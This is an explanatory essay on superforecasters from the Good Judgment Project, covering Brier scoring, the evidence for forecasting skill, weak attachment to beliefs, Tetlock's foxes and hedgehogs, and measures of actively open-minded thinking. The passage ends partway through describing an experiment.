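# The psychology of superforecasters and their weak attachment to any particular belief

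## Who are the superforecasters, and how do we know they are skilled?

Superforecasters are people who estimate the probability of future events, mostly in world politics and economics, with accuracy that is far above average and lasts from year to year. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year GJP ranked its volunteers by accuracy, named the top 2% superforecasters, and put most of them in teams together. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner made the group famous with their book *Superforecasting* (2015). They describe the typical superforecaster as someone who sees beliefs as "hypotheses to be tested, not treasures to be protected", a line quoted in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good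 Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

### The tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the forecasting contest. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) traces the contest to a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report, which urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' probability judgements. Five university-based teams took part, and each could recruit forecasters and combine their answers however it liked. Tetlock had earlier studied 284 political experts, who found it hard to beat even simple statistical models, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

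IARPA chose the questions, and each needed an answer that nobody could dispute afterwards. One, released on 8 November 2011, was "Will Bashar al-Assad remain President of Syria through January, 31 2012?" Another was about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, defined as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Questions in the first two seasons stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they wished until a question closed. Over the four seasons, of about nine months each, 482 questions were resolved.

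GJP found its volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests before they could start. In the first two seasons, 76% were US citizens, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes most of them as regular people and mentions a Brooklyn filmmaker, a retired pipe installer and a former ballroom dancer. However, they averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short test of visual pattern-finding, against 7.07 for a sample of first-year students in Toronto, and did about as well as MIT students on three trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. GJP's findings about good and poor forecasters therefore describe differences within an able, educated and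 largely male group.

After the first season, GJP took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve experimental conditions, 60 people in all, and formed five elite teams of 12. It promoted a new top 2% every year. Volunteers who gave probabilities qualified by their accuracy scores, and those who traded in GJP's play-money prediction markets qualified by their earnings. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) counts 261 elite forecasters in the fourth season. GJP chose them by rank alone and did not use their questionnaire answers, so it did not deliberately select for any way of thinking they have in common.

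### How the scoring works

The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the other as 0. A forecaster who gave Assad a 75% chance of remaining in office, which he did, would score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If Assad had fallen, the same forecast would have scored 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome. Some papers keep only one of the two squared terms, which halves every score and gives a range from 0 to 1.

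Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r* can expect a score of 2*p*(1 − *r*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*r*². The slope of that expression with respect to *r* is 4(*r* − *p*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* equals *p*.

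Spreading the probability evenly over all the options on GJP's questions would have earned a Brier score of 0.53, and the 743 volunteers whom Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed averaged 0.30. Kokotajlo calculates that someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, while someone who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13, close to the best individual superforecasters.

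Raw scores are unfair when people pick their own questions, as GJP's volunteers did, because some events are much easier to predict than others. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives a formula for standardizing scores within each question. It subtracts the average score of the other people who faced the question under the same conditions from the forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation of their scores. If the average on a question was 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a forecaster who scored 0.20 gets −1, and so does a forecaster who was one standard deviation better than average on a far easier question. Averaging these results over questions gives a person's standardized Brier score, and a score below zero is better than average.

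A Brier score also comes apart into three pieces:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen, and no forecaster can change it. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination, which some papers call resolution, is the ability to give clearly different probabilities to events that will happen and events that will not. If half the events in a set of questions happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, has no discrimination, and scores 0.5. Someone who answers 80% to half the questions and 20% to the others, with events happening at those rates, is just as well calibrated but has a discrimination of 0.18, and so scores 0.32.

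Superforecasters stand out mainly in discrimination. When Atanasov and colleagues combined the forecasts of each group in the fourth season, calibration error was nearly the same for superforecaster teams (0.009) and ordinary teams (0.008), but discrimination was 0.44 against 0.37. With uncertainty at 0.61 for both groups, their Brier scores were 0.18 and 0.25, where lower is better. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that individual superforecasters were better calibrated than individual members of ordinary teams, but pooling many people's forecasts probably removes much of that difference.

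GJP scored forecasts for every day a question stayed open, so it mattered how people changed their numbers as time passed. The standard for doing this well is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event is not. One GJP question, opened on 1 September 2011, was whether a deadly clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, which is odds of 0.25. If two months then passed without a clash, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.5, because two quiet months are certain if no clash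 is coming and about 50% likely if one is, since it could fall in the second half of the period. Multiplying the odds by 0.5 gives 0.125, or a probability of about 11%.

The best forecasters lowered their figures gradually in this way. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, which shows that sensible reasoning can score badly on a single question.

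### Reading the correlations

Much of the evidence about the traits of good forecasters consists of correlations with the standardized Brier score. Lower scores mean greater accuracy, so traits associated with accuracy correlate negatively with the score. For example, if a test correlates at −0.2 with the score, people who do well on the test tend to forecast better.

If a trait has nothing to do with accuracy, 50% of the people above the median on it will also be in the more accurate half of forecasters. That share rises to about 53% if the trait's correlation with accuracy is 0.1, and to about 67% if it is 0.5, assuming that both quantities follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation in accuracy between people, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. A trait with a correlation of 0.1 is almost useless for judging any one person, though it could slightly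 help someone choosing hundreds of forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein gathered 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and possible signs of it, from 16 manuscripts, and the median size was 0.23.

### Skill or luck

A contest with thousands of entrants has a top 2% even if everyone guesses. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) makes the point with a thousand chimps throwing darts at a list of stocks, one of whom will hit the next Google. If the first season's leaders had only been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second season, an effect called regression to the mean. Experts whom GJP informally surveyed disagreed. Some told the team to expect nothing from its "lucky 'supers'", and others expected them to keep doing well because of their past performance and high IQ.

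The clearest sign of skill is consistency across questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when a person's results on different questions are unrelated and approaches 1 when the same people keep doing well. They found an alpha of 0.88. But by the usual formula, an alpha of 0.88 over 100 to 200 questions means that scores on any two questions correlate at only about 0.05. Skill gives a forecaster a slight edge on each question that adds up over many, so a record of five or ten forecasts shows very little of it.

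The same researchers checked whether early results predicted later ones. After 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each, they identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the other 174 questions, over two years. The gap between the groups never closed, and it averaged 0.54 on the standardized scale, which is large given that the standard deviation of forecasters' overall scores was 0.29. The researchers excluded superforecasters from the analysis behind both results.

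Part of the lasting gap in accuracy may be due to the conditions GJP placed volunteers in. Some received training and some worked in teams, both of which helped, and most people in those conditions stayed in them for both years. Comparing people only with others in the same condition removes most of this problem. Using a measure of that kind, Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.75 between 515 forecasters' accuracy on one random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half. In a later IARPA tournament, where many volunteers had answered fewer questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.36 and 0.54.

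The link is weaker across seasons. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters' rankings correlated at 0.37 between the second and third seasons and at 0.44 between the third and fourth. These figures exclude everyone who had reached the elite, and removing the top of a distribution lowers the correlation. Tetlock and Gardner's book gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their standing the following year, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

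The 70% needs some care. Under GJP's rules people kept the *title* until they dropped out or asked to leave, so the figure is impressive only if it refers to a place in the new year's top 2%, which is how Kokotajlo reads it. On that reading some 30% fell out of the top group, so there was some regression after all. Yet Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found none in the group's average during the second season. Both can be true, because the promoted forecasters had moved into teams full of other excellent forecasters, and the new surroundings could make up for whatever luck had run out. The group's scores in that second season were far ahead of everyone else's, whether people made their forecasts early or late in the life of a question:

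| Average Brier score, second season | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

A superforecaster's guess in the first week was about as good as an untrained individual's in the last.

A popular comparison with professionals is much weaker evidence. Slate Star Codex and many others repeat the claim that GJP's forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. The Institute for Progress, in *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, traced this figure to an unpublished study that combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. When the same method was used for both groups, the advantage was 10%, too small to be statistically significant. Matching analysts who can read secret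 reports is still an achievement for volunteers with an internet connection.

The prediction markets provide better evidence that superforecasters had skill of their own. Some had qualified by trading in these markets, without ever receiving a Brier score. In the third season they joined the elite teams and had to state probabilities, and Atanasov and colleagues found them as accurate as new members who had qualified by stating probabilities. Returning superforecasters were more accurate than both groups, perhaps because they had practiced in a strong team, or because a second year of results had removed those who had only been lucky.

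GJP did not randomly assign its promoted forecasters to elite teams or independent work, so its data cannot fully separate the effect of their talent from that of their environment. Atanasov and colleagues report that 122 elite forecasters did work independently in the fourth season, in their own prediction market, but 22 of them had chosen to move there from the elite teams, and most of the rest came straight from the ordinary markets. Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". They offer four mutually reinforcing explanations: abilities and thinking styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and an enriched environment. Weak attachment to one's own beliefs would belong among the thinking styles.

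## What does it mean to be weakly attached to a belief?

People are attached to a belief when they are reluctant to revise it or give it up because it is theirs. Most people know the feeling from arguments, when conceding a point seems like a loss even if it has no practical consequences. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner sum up what superforecasters do with a slogan about treating beliefs as hypotheses, although they admit that any such slogan is too simple.

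A hypothesis is a claim that some possible observation would count against. A passage from *Superforecasting*, reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”*, describes a belief that no result could have disproved. Galen, physician to Rome's emperors in the second century, claimed that a treatment of his cured everyone except the incurable, and he knew which patients were incurable because they died. If he had treated this belief as a hypothesis, he would have decided beforehand how many deaths would count against it.

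Tetlock and Gardner compare a person's beliefs to the tower of wooden blocks in the game Jenga, from which players pull blocks until it falls. Tetlock used to believe that the economist John Maynard Keynes had said "When the facts change, I change my mind." That belief was a block at the top of the tower and supported nothing else, so he could easily give it up. A superforecaster named Jean-Pierre is more reluctant to change forecasts in his own specialty, because those blocks are near the core, next to his picture of himself.

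A belief may be hard to give up for two reasons. One is that many other beliefs depend on it, so it makes sense to ask for a lot of evidence before dropping it. A physicist who reads about a machine that produces more energy than it uses should doubt the report, because many experimentally confirmed results depend on the conservation of energy. The other reason is attachment, the extra resistance that comes from self-image. A rough test for attachment is whether people would ask for just as much evidence if the belief were someone else's.

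Tetlock and Gardner also separate doubt about one's claims from doubt about oneself. Their example is the professional poker player Annie Duke, who thinks players need humility towards the game, which is too complicated for anyone to master, but not towards their opponents. In the same way, a superforecaster can believe both "I am better at this than most people" and "I have probably missed something on this question." The first belief makes hours of research seem worthwhile, and the second prompts the forecaster to look for what they missed. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that GJP's most successful forecasters saw forecasting as a skill built through long practice, not an inborn gift. A person with that view can admit a mistake without concluding that they lack talent.

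### Two forecasters who both say 90%

Suppose Anna and Ben both give a 90% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. A week later there is shelling on the border. They agree that such shelling is three times as likely if the ceasefire will collapse as if it will hold. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it will hold should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Anna moves to 75%, but Ben tells himself that a few shells change nothing and stays at 90%. Then the general who negotiated the truce resigns, and this news is also three times as likely if a collapse is coming. The odds fall to 1:1, so Anna moves to 50%. Ben decides that the general must have had personal reasons and stays at 90%.

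Ben's first refusal to update worsens his expected score only slightly. If the right probability is 75%, Anna's expected Brier score is 0.375 and Ben's is 0.42. After the resignation, their expected scores are 0.50 and 0.82. The expected penalty for missing the right probability is twice the square of the distance between it and the forecast, so it grows quickly as someone ignores one piece of news after another.

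Their first forecasts could not have revealed this difference, because *confidence* is separate from attachment. Low confidence means giving a probability near 50%, and Anna was as sure as Ben at the start. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost half a million forecasts by 2,860 GJP forecasters and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with a small overconfidence of 3%. As information came in, they grew more confident at about the same rate as they grew more accurate, so changing one's mind often means becoming more certain.

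*Willingness to revise* is also distinct from a lack of attachment. Imagine a third forecaster, Clara, who says 90% and then forgets about the question. She isn't attached to her number, but it stays as fixed as Ben's. A fourth forecaster may change his number whenever a teammate objects, so he revises easily but doesn't respond to evidence. Researchers who see only people's forecasts will find it hard to tell Ben from Clara.

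Ben's ego sets him apart. If the 90% had been Anna's forecast and he had been checking it for her, he would probably have lowered it after the shelling. *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of GJP, emphasizes that superforecasters treat beliefs as provisional judgments rather than markers of identity.

Anna may still be vain. She may care a great deal about being accurate *overall* and check her ranking every morning. Mellers and colleagues found that the better forecasters in GJP had a competitive streak. Someone whose pride rests on a long record of scored forecasts has good reason to revise a bad 90% forecast quickly. Tetlock and Gardner use the term "perpetual beta" for this combination of ambition and willingness to revise.

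Forecasting tournaments encourage people to take pride in their track record. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, Tetlock explains that a tournament holds people accountable only for accuracy, and that nobody earns points by cheering for their own political side. He considers this extremely unusual in social life. A columnist or a minister often gains by standing firm, so someone who seems unattached to their beliefs in a tournament might behave more like Ben at work.

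### Why weak attachment is not vagueness

Avoiding definite statements makes it easier to hold on to a belief, because vague language hides mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Vague language can also mislead the people who rely on it. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a roughly 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that it was more likely to work than they believed.

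Superforecasters use finer probabilities than other people, saying 63% where others say 60%, and a test shows that this precision reflects knowledge. When researchers rounded the forecasts and scored them again, the rounded versions were less accurate. Rounding would have done no harm if the extra digits had been there only to look precise.

Mellers and colleagues describe a test of this kind on more than 750,000 GJP forecasts from over 1,700 people. The researchers sorted each probability into one of seven categories and replaced it with the category's midpoint. They tried both the seven categories that US intelligence analysts use, which are of unequal width, and seven equal ones. The scores below appear to use the halved scale, from 0 to 1.

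| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Increase with the agencies' categories | Increase with equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

Rounding hardly affected untrained people, but it made superforecasters clearly worse. Percentages exaggerate the contrast because superforecasters' scores were so low to begin with, but their scores still rose by about 0.006 and 0.010, six to ten times the 0.001 rise for untrained individuals. Under the agencies' categories, the median increase for superforecasters was only 1.7%, which was less than the average. With equal categories the median increase was 10.2%, so that loss was not due to a few unusual people.

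This precision helps anyone who wants to revise their beliefs gradually. If probabilities are sorted into seven equal categories, a move from 60% to 65% doesn't show up, because both numbers fall into the same category. Tetlock told Cowen that forecasters could distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty on the kind of question intelligence agencies ask, and that three or four decimal places would be absurd.

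The researchers found that education, cognitive ability and thinking style did not predict how finely a person could usefully distinguish between probabilities, so the rounding result does not show that open-minded people are more precise. Accuracy was the strongest predictor, and people who had received training or updated their forecasts more often also made finer useful distinctions. Superforecasters can hold their beliefs loosely and state them precisely, but their precision seems to come from practice.

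### Experts and their own odds

The first large body of evidence on attachment came before GJP. In the 1980s Tetlock watched political advisers explain away their errors about the Soviet Union, according to the summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). Liberals had been sure that President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse surprised both camps, but each interpreted the events to fit what it already believed.

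Tetlock then spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts who made a living by commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes a typical question, in which an expert might spread ten points over three outcomes for a government at the next election, depending on how likely it was to lose ground, keep its position or gain strength. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) gives a total of 82,361 forecasts, while Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000 predictions. The larger figure probably counts each of a question's three probabilities separately.

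Experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while years of experience and work in the relevant field made no noticeable difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place experts on a scale between foxes and hedgehogs, names he took from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus that Isaiah Berlin had made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained most events by a favourite theory. Foxes drew on many ideas, accepted that some of them conflicted, and were less sure of themselves. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the introduction to a debate on expert prediction, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", and foxes often used "although" and "but" in their explanations.

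Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, although even foxes lost to simple statistical models. But when Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each group, the two averages were about equally accurate. The averaged fox forecast beat about 70% of individual foxes, while the averaged hedgehog forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs evidently made large errors in opposite directions, which cancelled out in the average.

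Hedgehogs' lower accuracy does not by itself show that they were attached to their views, since their theories may have been worse. Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds as much as what they had said earlier implied they should. Before an event, he asked how confident they were in their view of the situation, and how likely each outcome would be if that view was right and if a rival view was right. After the event, he asked about their confidence again. He could use Bayes' rule to calculate from the earlier answers how much their confidence should have changed, so he did not have to judge whose theory was better.

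For example, an imaginary expert was 80% sure in 1988 that the Soviet system could not reform. She thought the Communist Party had an 80% chance of becoming more authoritarian if she was right, and a 40% chance if her rivals were right. The party did not become more authoritarian, which had a 20% chance of happening if she was right and a 60% chance if they were, so the likelihood ratio is one third. Her odds should fall from 4 to 1.33, and her confidence from 80% to 57%.

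When events surprised them, foxes made 59% of the change in confidence implied by their own numbers, and hedgehogs made 19%, according to Collins. In the example, a typical fox would drop to about 67% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%. On some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after a failure. Foxes were less attached to their beliefs than hedgehogs, but they still changed them too little. Both groups also tended to judge the odds as if their own view was certainly right, and few experts considered how likely an event would be if someone else's view were right unless Tetlock asked.

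Some of the shortfall may have been reasonable. An expert might have since learned other things, or realised that her first odds were careless. Experts offered many such explanations, which Tetlock called belief-system defences. The two classic ones are that the predicted event almost happened and that it will still happen later. People who had expected a harsher Soviet regime could point to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, which failed within days. Others claimed to have made "the right mistake", because it was better to overestimate a danger than to miss it. Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the long-term trends they believed in.

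Any of these defences may be correct in a particular case, and the coup might have succeeded. The defences are suspicious because many experts asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none excused a rival on the same grounds. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for them, the gap between foxes and hedgehogs remained. The appeal to long-term trends fails because hedgehogs disagreed with one another about where the world was heading, so only a few of them could have been right.

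Faulty memory also helped to protect beliefs, since a person who misremembers a forecast as correct sees nothing to revise. Many experts later claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had, though foxes did this less than hedgehogs. Tetlock and colleagues add that experts with a high need for closure, a wish to settle questions quickly, exaggerated their skill most on long-range forecasts in their own field and were especially likely to resist admitting mistakes. This fits the Jenga comparison, in which the beliefs closest to a person's professional identity are the hardest blocks to move.

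The study has two weaknesses as evidence about attachment. First, the experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get their cooperation and they were not competing. Many may have answered without much thought. Second, he did not assign anyone to think like a fox, so foxes and hedgehogs may have differed in other ways that affected both their accuracy and their readiness to revise.

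Foxes also did worse than hedgehogs in one exercise. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. Then he split the possibilities into many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results and economic downturns. The probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes. Foxes gave some weight to every scenario because they readily saw how things might turn out differently. When they scaled their numbers down to add up to 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

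### When commitment to a theory is useful

Cowen raised a more general objection with Tetlock. He suggested that perfectly rational scientists would adopt the opinions of the smartest and best-trained people before them, and that science might exist only because most scientists overrate their own ideas. Tetlock's experience in his own tournament shows how this could work in forecasting. In the second season he could see GJP's combined forecast, which was beating 99.8% of the people whose forecasts went into it. He knew he was unlikely to improve on it, but he changed the numbers on some questions where he thought it was too extreme, and finished in the middle of the superforecasters instead of near the top. Copying the combined forecast would have earned him a better score, but it would be useless if everyone copied it.

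Hedgehogs can also be useful to the people they advise. During Tschoegl's six years as an economist for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, his clients, who managed investment funds, wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Tschoegl and Armstrong describe the clients' approach as a rule of thumb, which was to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. A hedgehog who moves towards the consensus after every objection is no use to such a client. On this account, some of the stubbornness that Tetlock measured in hedgehogs is part of their job.

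Other critics questioned whether he had tested hedgehogs on the right task. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) relates the economist John Cochrane's argument that nobody can do well at unconditional forecasts, such as what the economy will do next year. Cochrane thought hedgehogs were good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would change if the government introduced a large stimulus. This is a reasonable point, because a theory about one cause may be correct and still predict badly when many other causes are at work. But it is hard to check, because the government either passes the stimulus or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

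Tetlock concedes a good deal to his critics. He told Cowen that there was much truth in the argument about science, that research takes "quasi-irrational persistence", and that the great scientific achievements often come from hedgehogs. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for scientists and business people, Tetlock (2015) explained why. Scientists prize theories that explain many facts with few principles, and finding one requires pushing a single idea as far as it will go. He found it perverse that this style works so well in basic science and so poorly in forecasting messy events. He also called foxes somewhat parasitic, since they collect the best pieces of hedgehogs' theories, and thought they would probably do worse without hedgehogs to borrow from. He cited the columnist Thomas Friedman as a hedgehog who asks very good questions, though he knew of no evidence that Friedman forecasts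 well.

This is a defence of having hedgehogs around, but it leaves open whether any individual needs to be attached to a belief. People can persist with an idea they think is probably false. A scientist who gives a theory a 10% chance of being true may sensibly spend five years on it if success would be important enough, and can lower the 10% when an experiment fails. The online essay *rationalism and social rationalism* makes a similar distinction, recommending some pigheadedness in what people advocate while allowing other aspects of belief to differ.

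It is less clear whether people can work this way. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which sincere dissenters got others to think more about opposing views than devil's advocates did. In Tschoegl's experience, clients ignored a forecaster who presented a scenario but said he did not think it very likely. A scientist who gives a theory only a 10% chance may also find it harder to raise money, recruit students and keep going after a bad year. Tetlock admits he was overconfident at many points in his career, when he took on problems that looked impossible and often were.

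## How have these dispositions been measured?

Before each season, GJP's volunteers filled in questionnaires about how they think. Several measured something close to attachment to beliefs, though none used that name. The most important was a short scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly. Psychologist Jonathan Baron, of the University of Pennsylvania, set out the theory behind AOT in the 1980s.

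### Baron's theory of good thinking

In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, Baron (2018) describes all thinking as search and inference. People search for possible answers, relevant evidence, and goals, which determine how much each piece of evidence matters. They then use the evidence and goals to judge the answers. For someone forecasting whether a ceasefire will last, the evidence might include news reports and the history of earlier ceasefires, and the goal is an accurate probability.

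In Baron's theory, good thinkers keep searching as long as they expect the benefit to justify the time and effort. They look for evidence that could help them choose between the possible answers, because collecting more reasons for an answer they would choose anyway wastes time. They give no extra weight to an answer just because it is already their favourite. Their confidence depends on the balance of the evidence and on how much thinking they have done.

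The Brier score can be used to measure the value of looking for evidence. Suppose a forecaster who says 60% could call an expert, and the call is equally likely to move her to 80% or to 40%. Making the call improves her expected score from 0.48 to 0.40. If nothing the expert said could move her from 60%, the call would not improve her expected score. So someone like Ben, who would stay at 90% whatever the news, has little reason to look for evidence. Attachment to a belief can reduce how much people search, as well as distort how they interpret what they find.

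Baron describes a study by Perkins and colleagues in which students wrote their thoughts on difficult public questions, such as whether more money for schools would significantly improve teaching. Most gave more arguments for their own side. When the researchers asked them to try harder on both sides, the students found very few new arguments for their own side but many for the other. They had been able to think of the opposing arguments but had not looked for them. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's existing view myside bias.

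### GJP's three scales of open-mindedness

Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned Baron's idea into a questionnaire in 1997, and it had 41 items by 2007 (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*). Baron selected and edited a handful of these items for the general population, and GJP used the resulting seven-item version. Volunteers rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Three statements favour open-mindedness, including "People should revise their beliefs in response to new information or evidence." The other four oppose it, including "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", so researchers reverse those answers, turning a 2 into a 6. A person's score is the average of the seven answers after this reversal.

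The second questionnaire used eleven items to measure need for closure, which includes a dislike of ambiguity and a wish to settle questions quickly. A low score indicates open-mindedness. Need for closure is a wish to reach some conclusion, so it differs from attachment to a particular one. But a person who settles a question early to escape uncertainty also has a motive not to reopen it.

The third was a single question, which summed up Berlin's contrast between foxes and hedgehogs and asked volunteers which they resembled more when making predictions. They placed themselves on a five-point scale from very fox-like (1) to very hedgehog-like (5). Mellers and colleagues give these figures for the three measures:

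| Measure | Items | Answer scale | Average | Lowest and highest | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 7 | 1–7 | 5.91 | 4 and 7 | 0.65 |
| Need for closure | 11 | 1–7 | 3.34 | 1.45 and 5.09 | 0.55 |
| Fox or hedgehog | 1 | 1–5 | 3.82 | 1.9 and 6 | none |

The last row cannot be right, because nobody can score 6 on a five-point scale and a single answer cannot be 1.9. The numbers look like averages of several items on a longer scale, though a misprint is also possible, since the same published table gives the average number of questions attempted as 21 where the text has 121. Mellers and colleagues conclude from the 3.82 that the average volunteer felt slightly more like a hedgehog. That follows if the midpoint is 3, but on a seven-point scale the midpoint would be 4, and the average volunteer would have leaned slightly towards the fox.

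The AOT scores have a different problem, which is that most volunteers agreed with the scale's statements. The lowest score among the 743 volunteers was 4, the neutral point, so none of them rejected open-mindedness overall. The scale had to separate good forecasters from poor ones within this group.

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency that Mellers and colleagues also applied to forecasters' accuracy. Researchers often hope for at least 0.7. An alpha of 0.65 on seven items means that answers to two items correlate at only about 0.21 on average, and an alpha of 0.55 on eleven items means about 0.10. Inconsistent answers make real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and accuracy were 0.20, noise in both measures would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.15.

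The three measures also correlate only weakly with one another, though Mellers and colleagues expected them to capture related sides of one flexible, open-minded style. Actively open-minded thinking correlated at −0.20 with need for closure and at −0.09 with calling oneself a hedgehog. Correcting the first figure for measurement noise strengthens it to about −0.33, which still leaves almost 90% of the variation in one trait unexplained by the other. It therefore helps to name the scale when describing superforecasters as "open-minded".

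### Fate and chance

GJP also asked forecasters about their belief in fate. Knowt's *The Superforecaster's Mindset*, a set of study notes on a chapter of Tetlock and Gardner's book, gives two of the statements that people reacted to, one favouring fate ("Events unfold according to God's plan") and one favouring chance ("Nothing is inevitable"). The answers produced a "fate score" on a nine-point scale, and superforecasters had the lowest scores. Miessler's *how to be a super forecaster* lists further themes from Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, such as whether everything happens for a reason and whether there are any accidents.

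In an Edge seminar session published as *Skillful Backward and Forward Reasoning in Time* (2015), Tetlock described how belief in fate shows up in conversation. When researchers ask people to imagine how they might never have met the love of their life, most become more convinced that the meeting was meant to be. Superforecasters find that idea absurd and accept that they could easily have married someone else.

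The fate score is only indirect evidence about attachment. People who see history as inevitable may find it hard to imagine that one of their forecasts came true by luck, and so may learn less from their record. But a devout forecaster might agree with the statement about God's plan and still revise a forecast about Greek debt as readily as anyone else. Tetlock connected the topic of fate with "self-subversion", a term he took from the economist Albert Hirschman. A self-subverting liberal dislikes Reagan but admits that the Soviet Union might still exist if he had not been president. That is a better sign of weak attachment than a low fate score, because the liberal concedes a point that matters to their own side.

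### Does AOT predict accuracy, and how?

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested the seven-item scale in three online studies, reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. They compared AOT with three other traits that might make people persist with a problem: need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking), grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and maximizing (looking for the best option instead of one that is good enough).

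In the first study, 183 people saw a screen of scattered objects, for example 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds. They said which type of object was most common and gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. Before answering they could look again as often as they liked, and they looked 5.7 times on average. They picked the right type 72% of the time, but only 52% of their ranges contained the true number.

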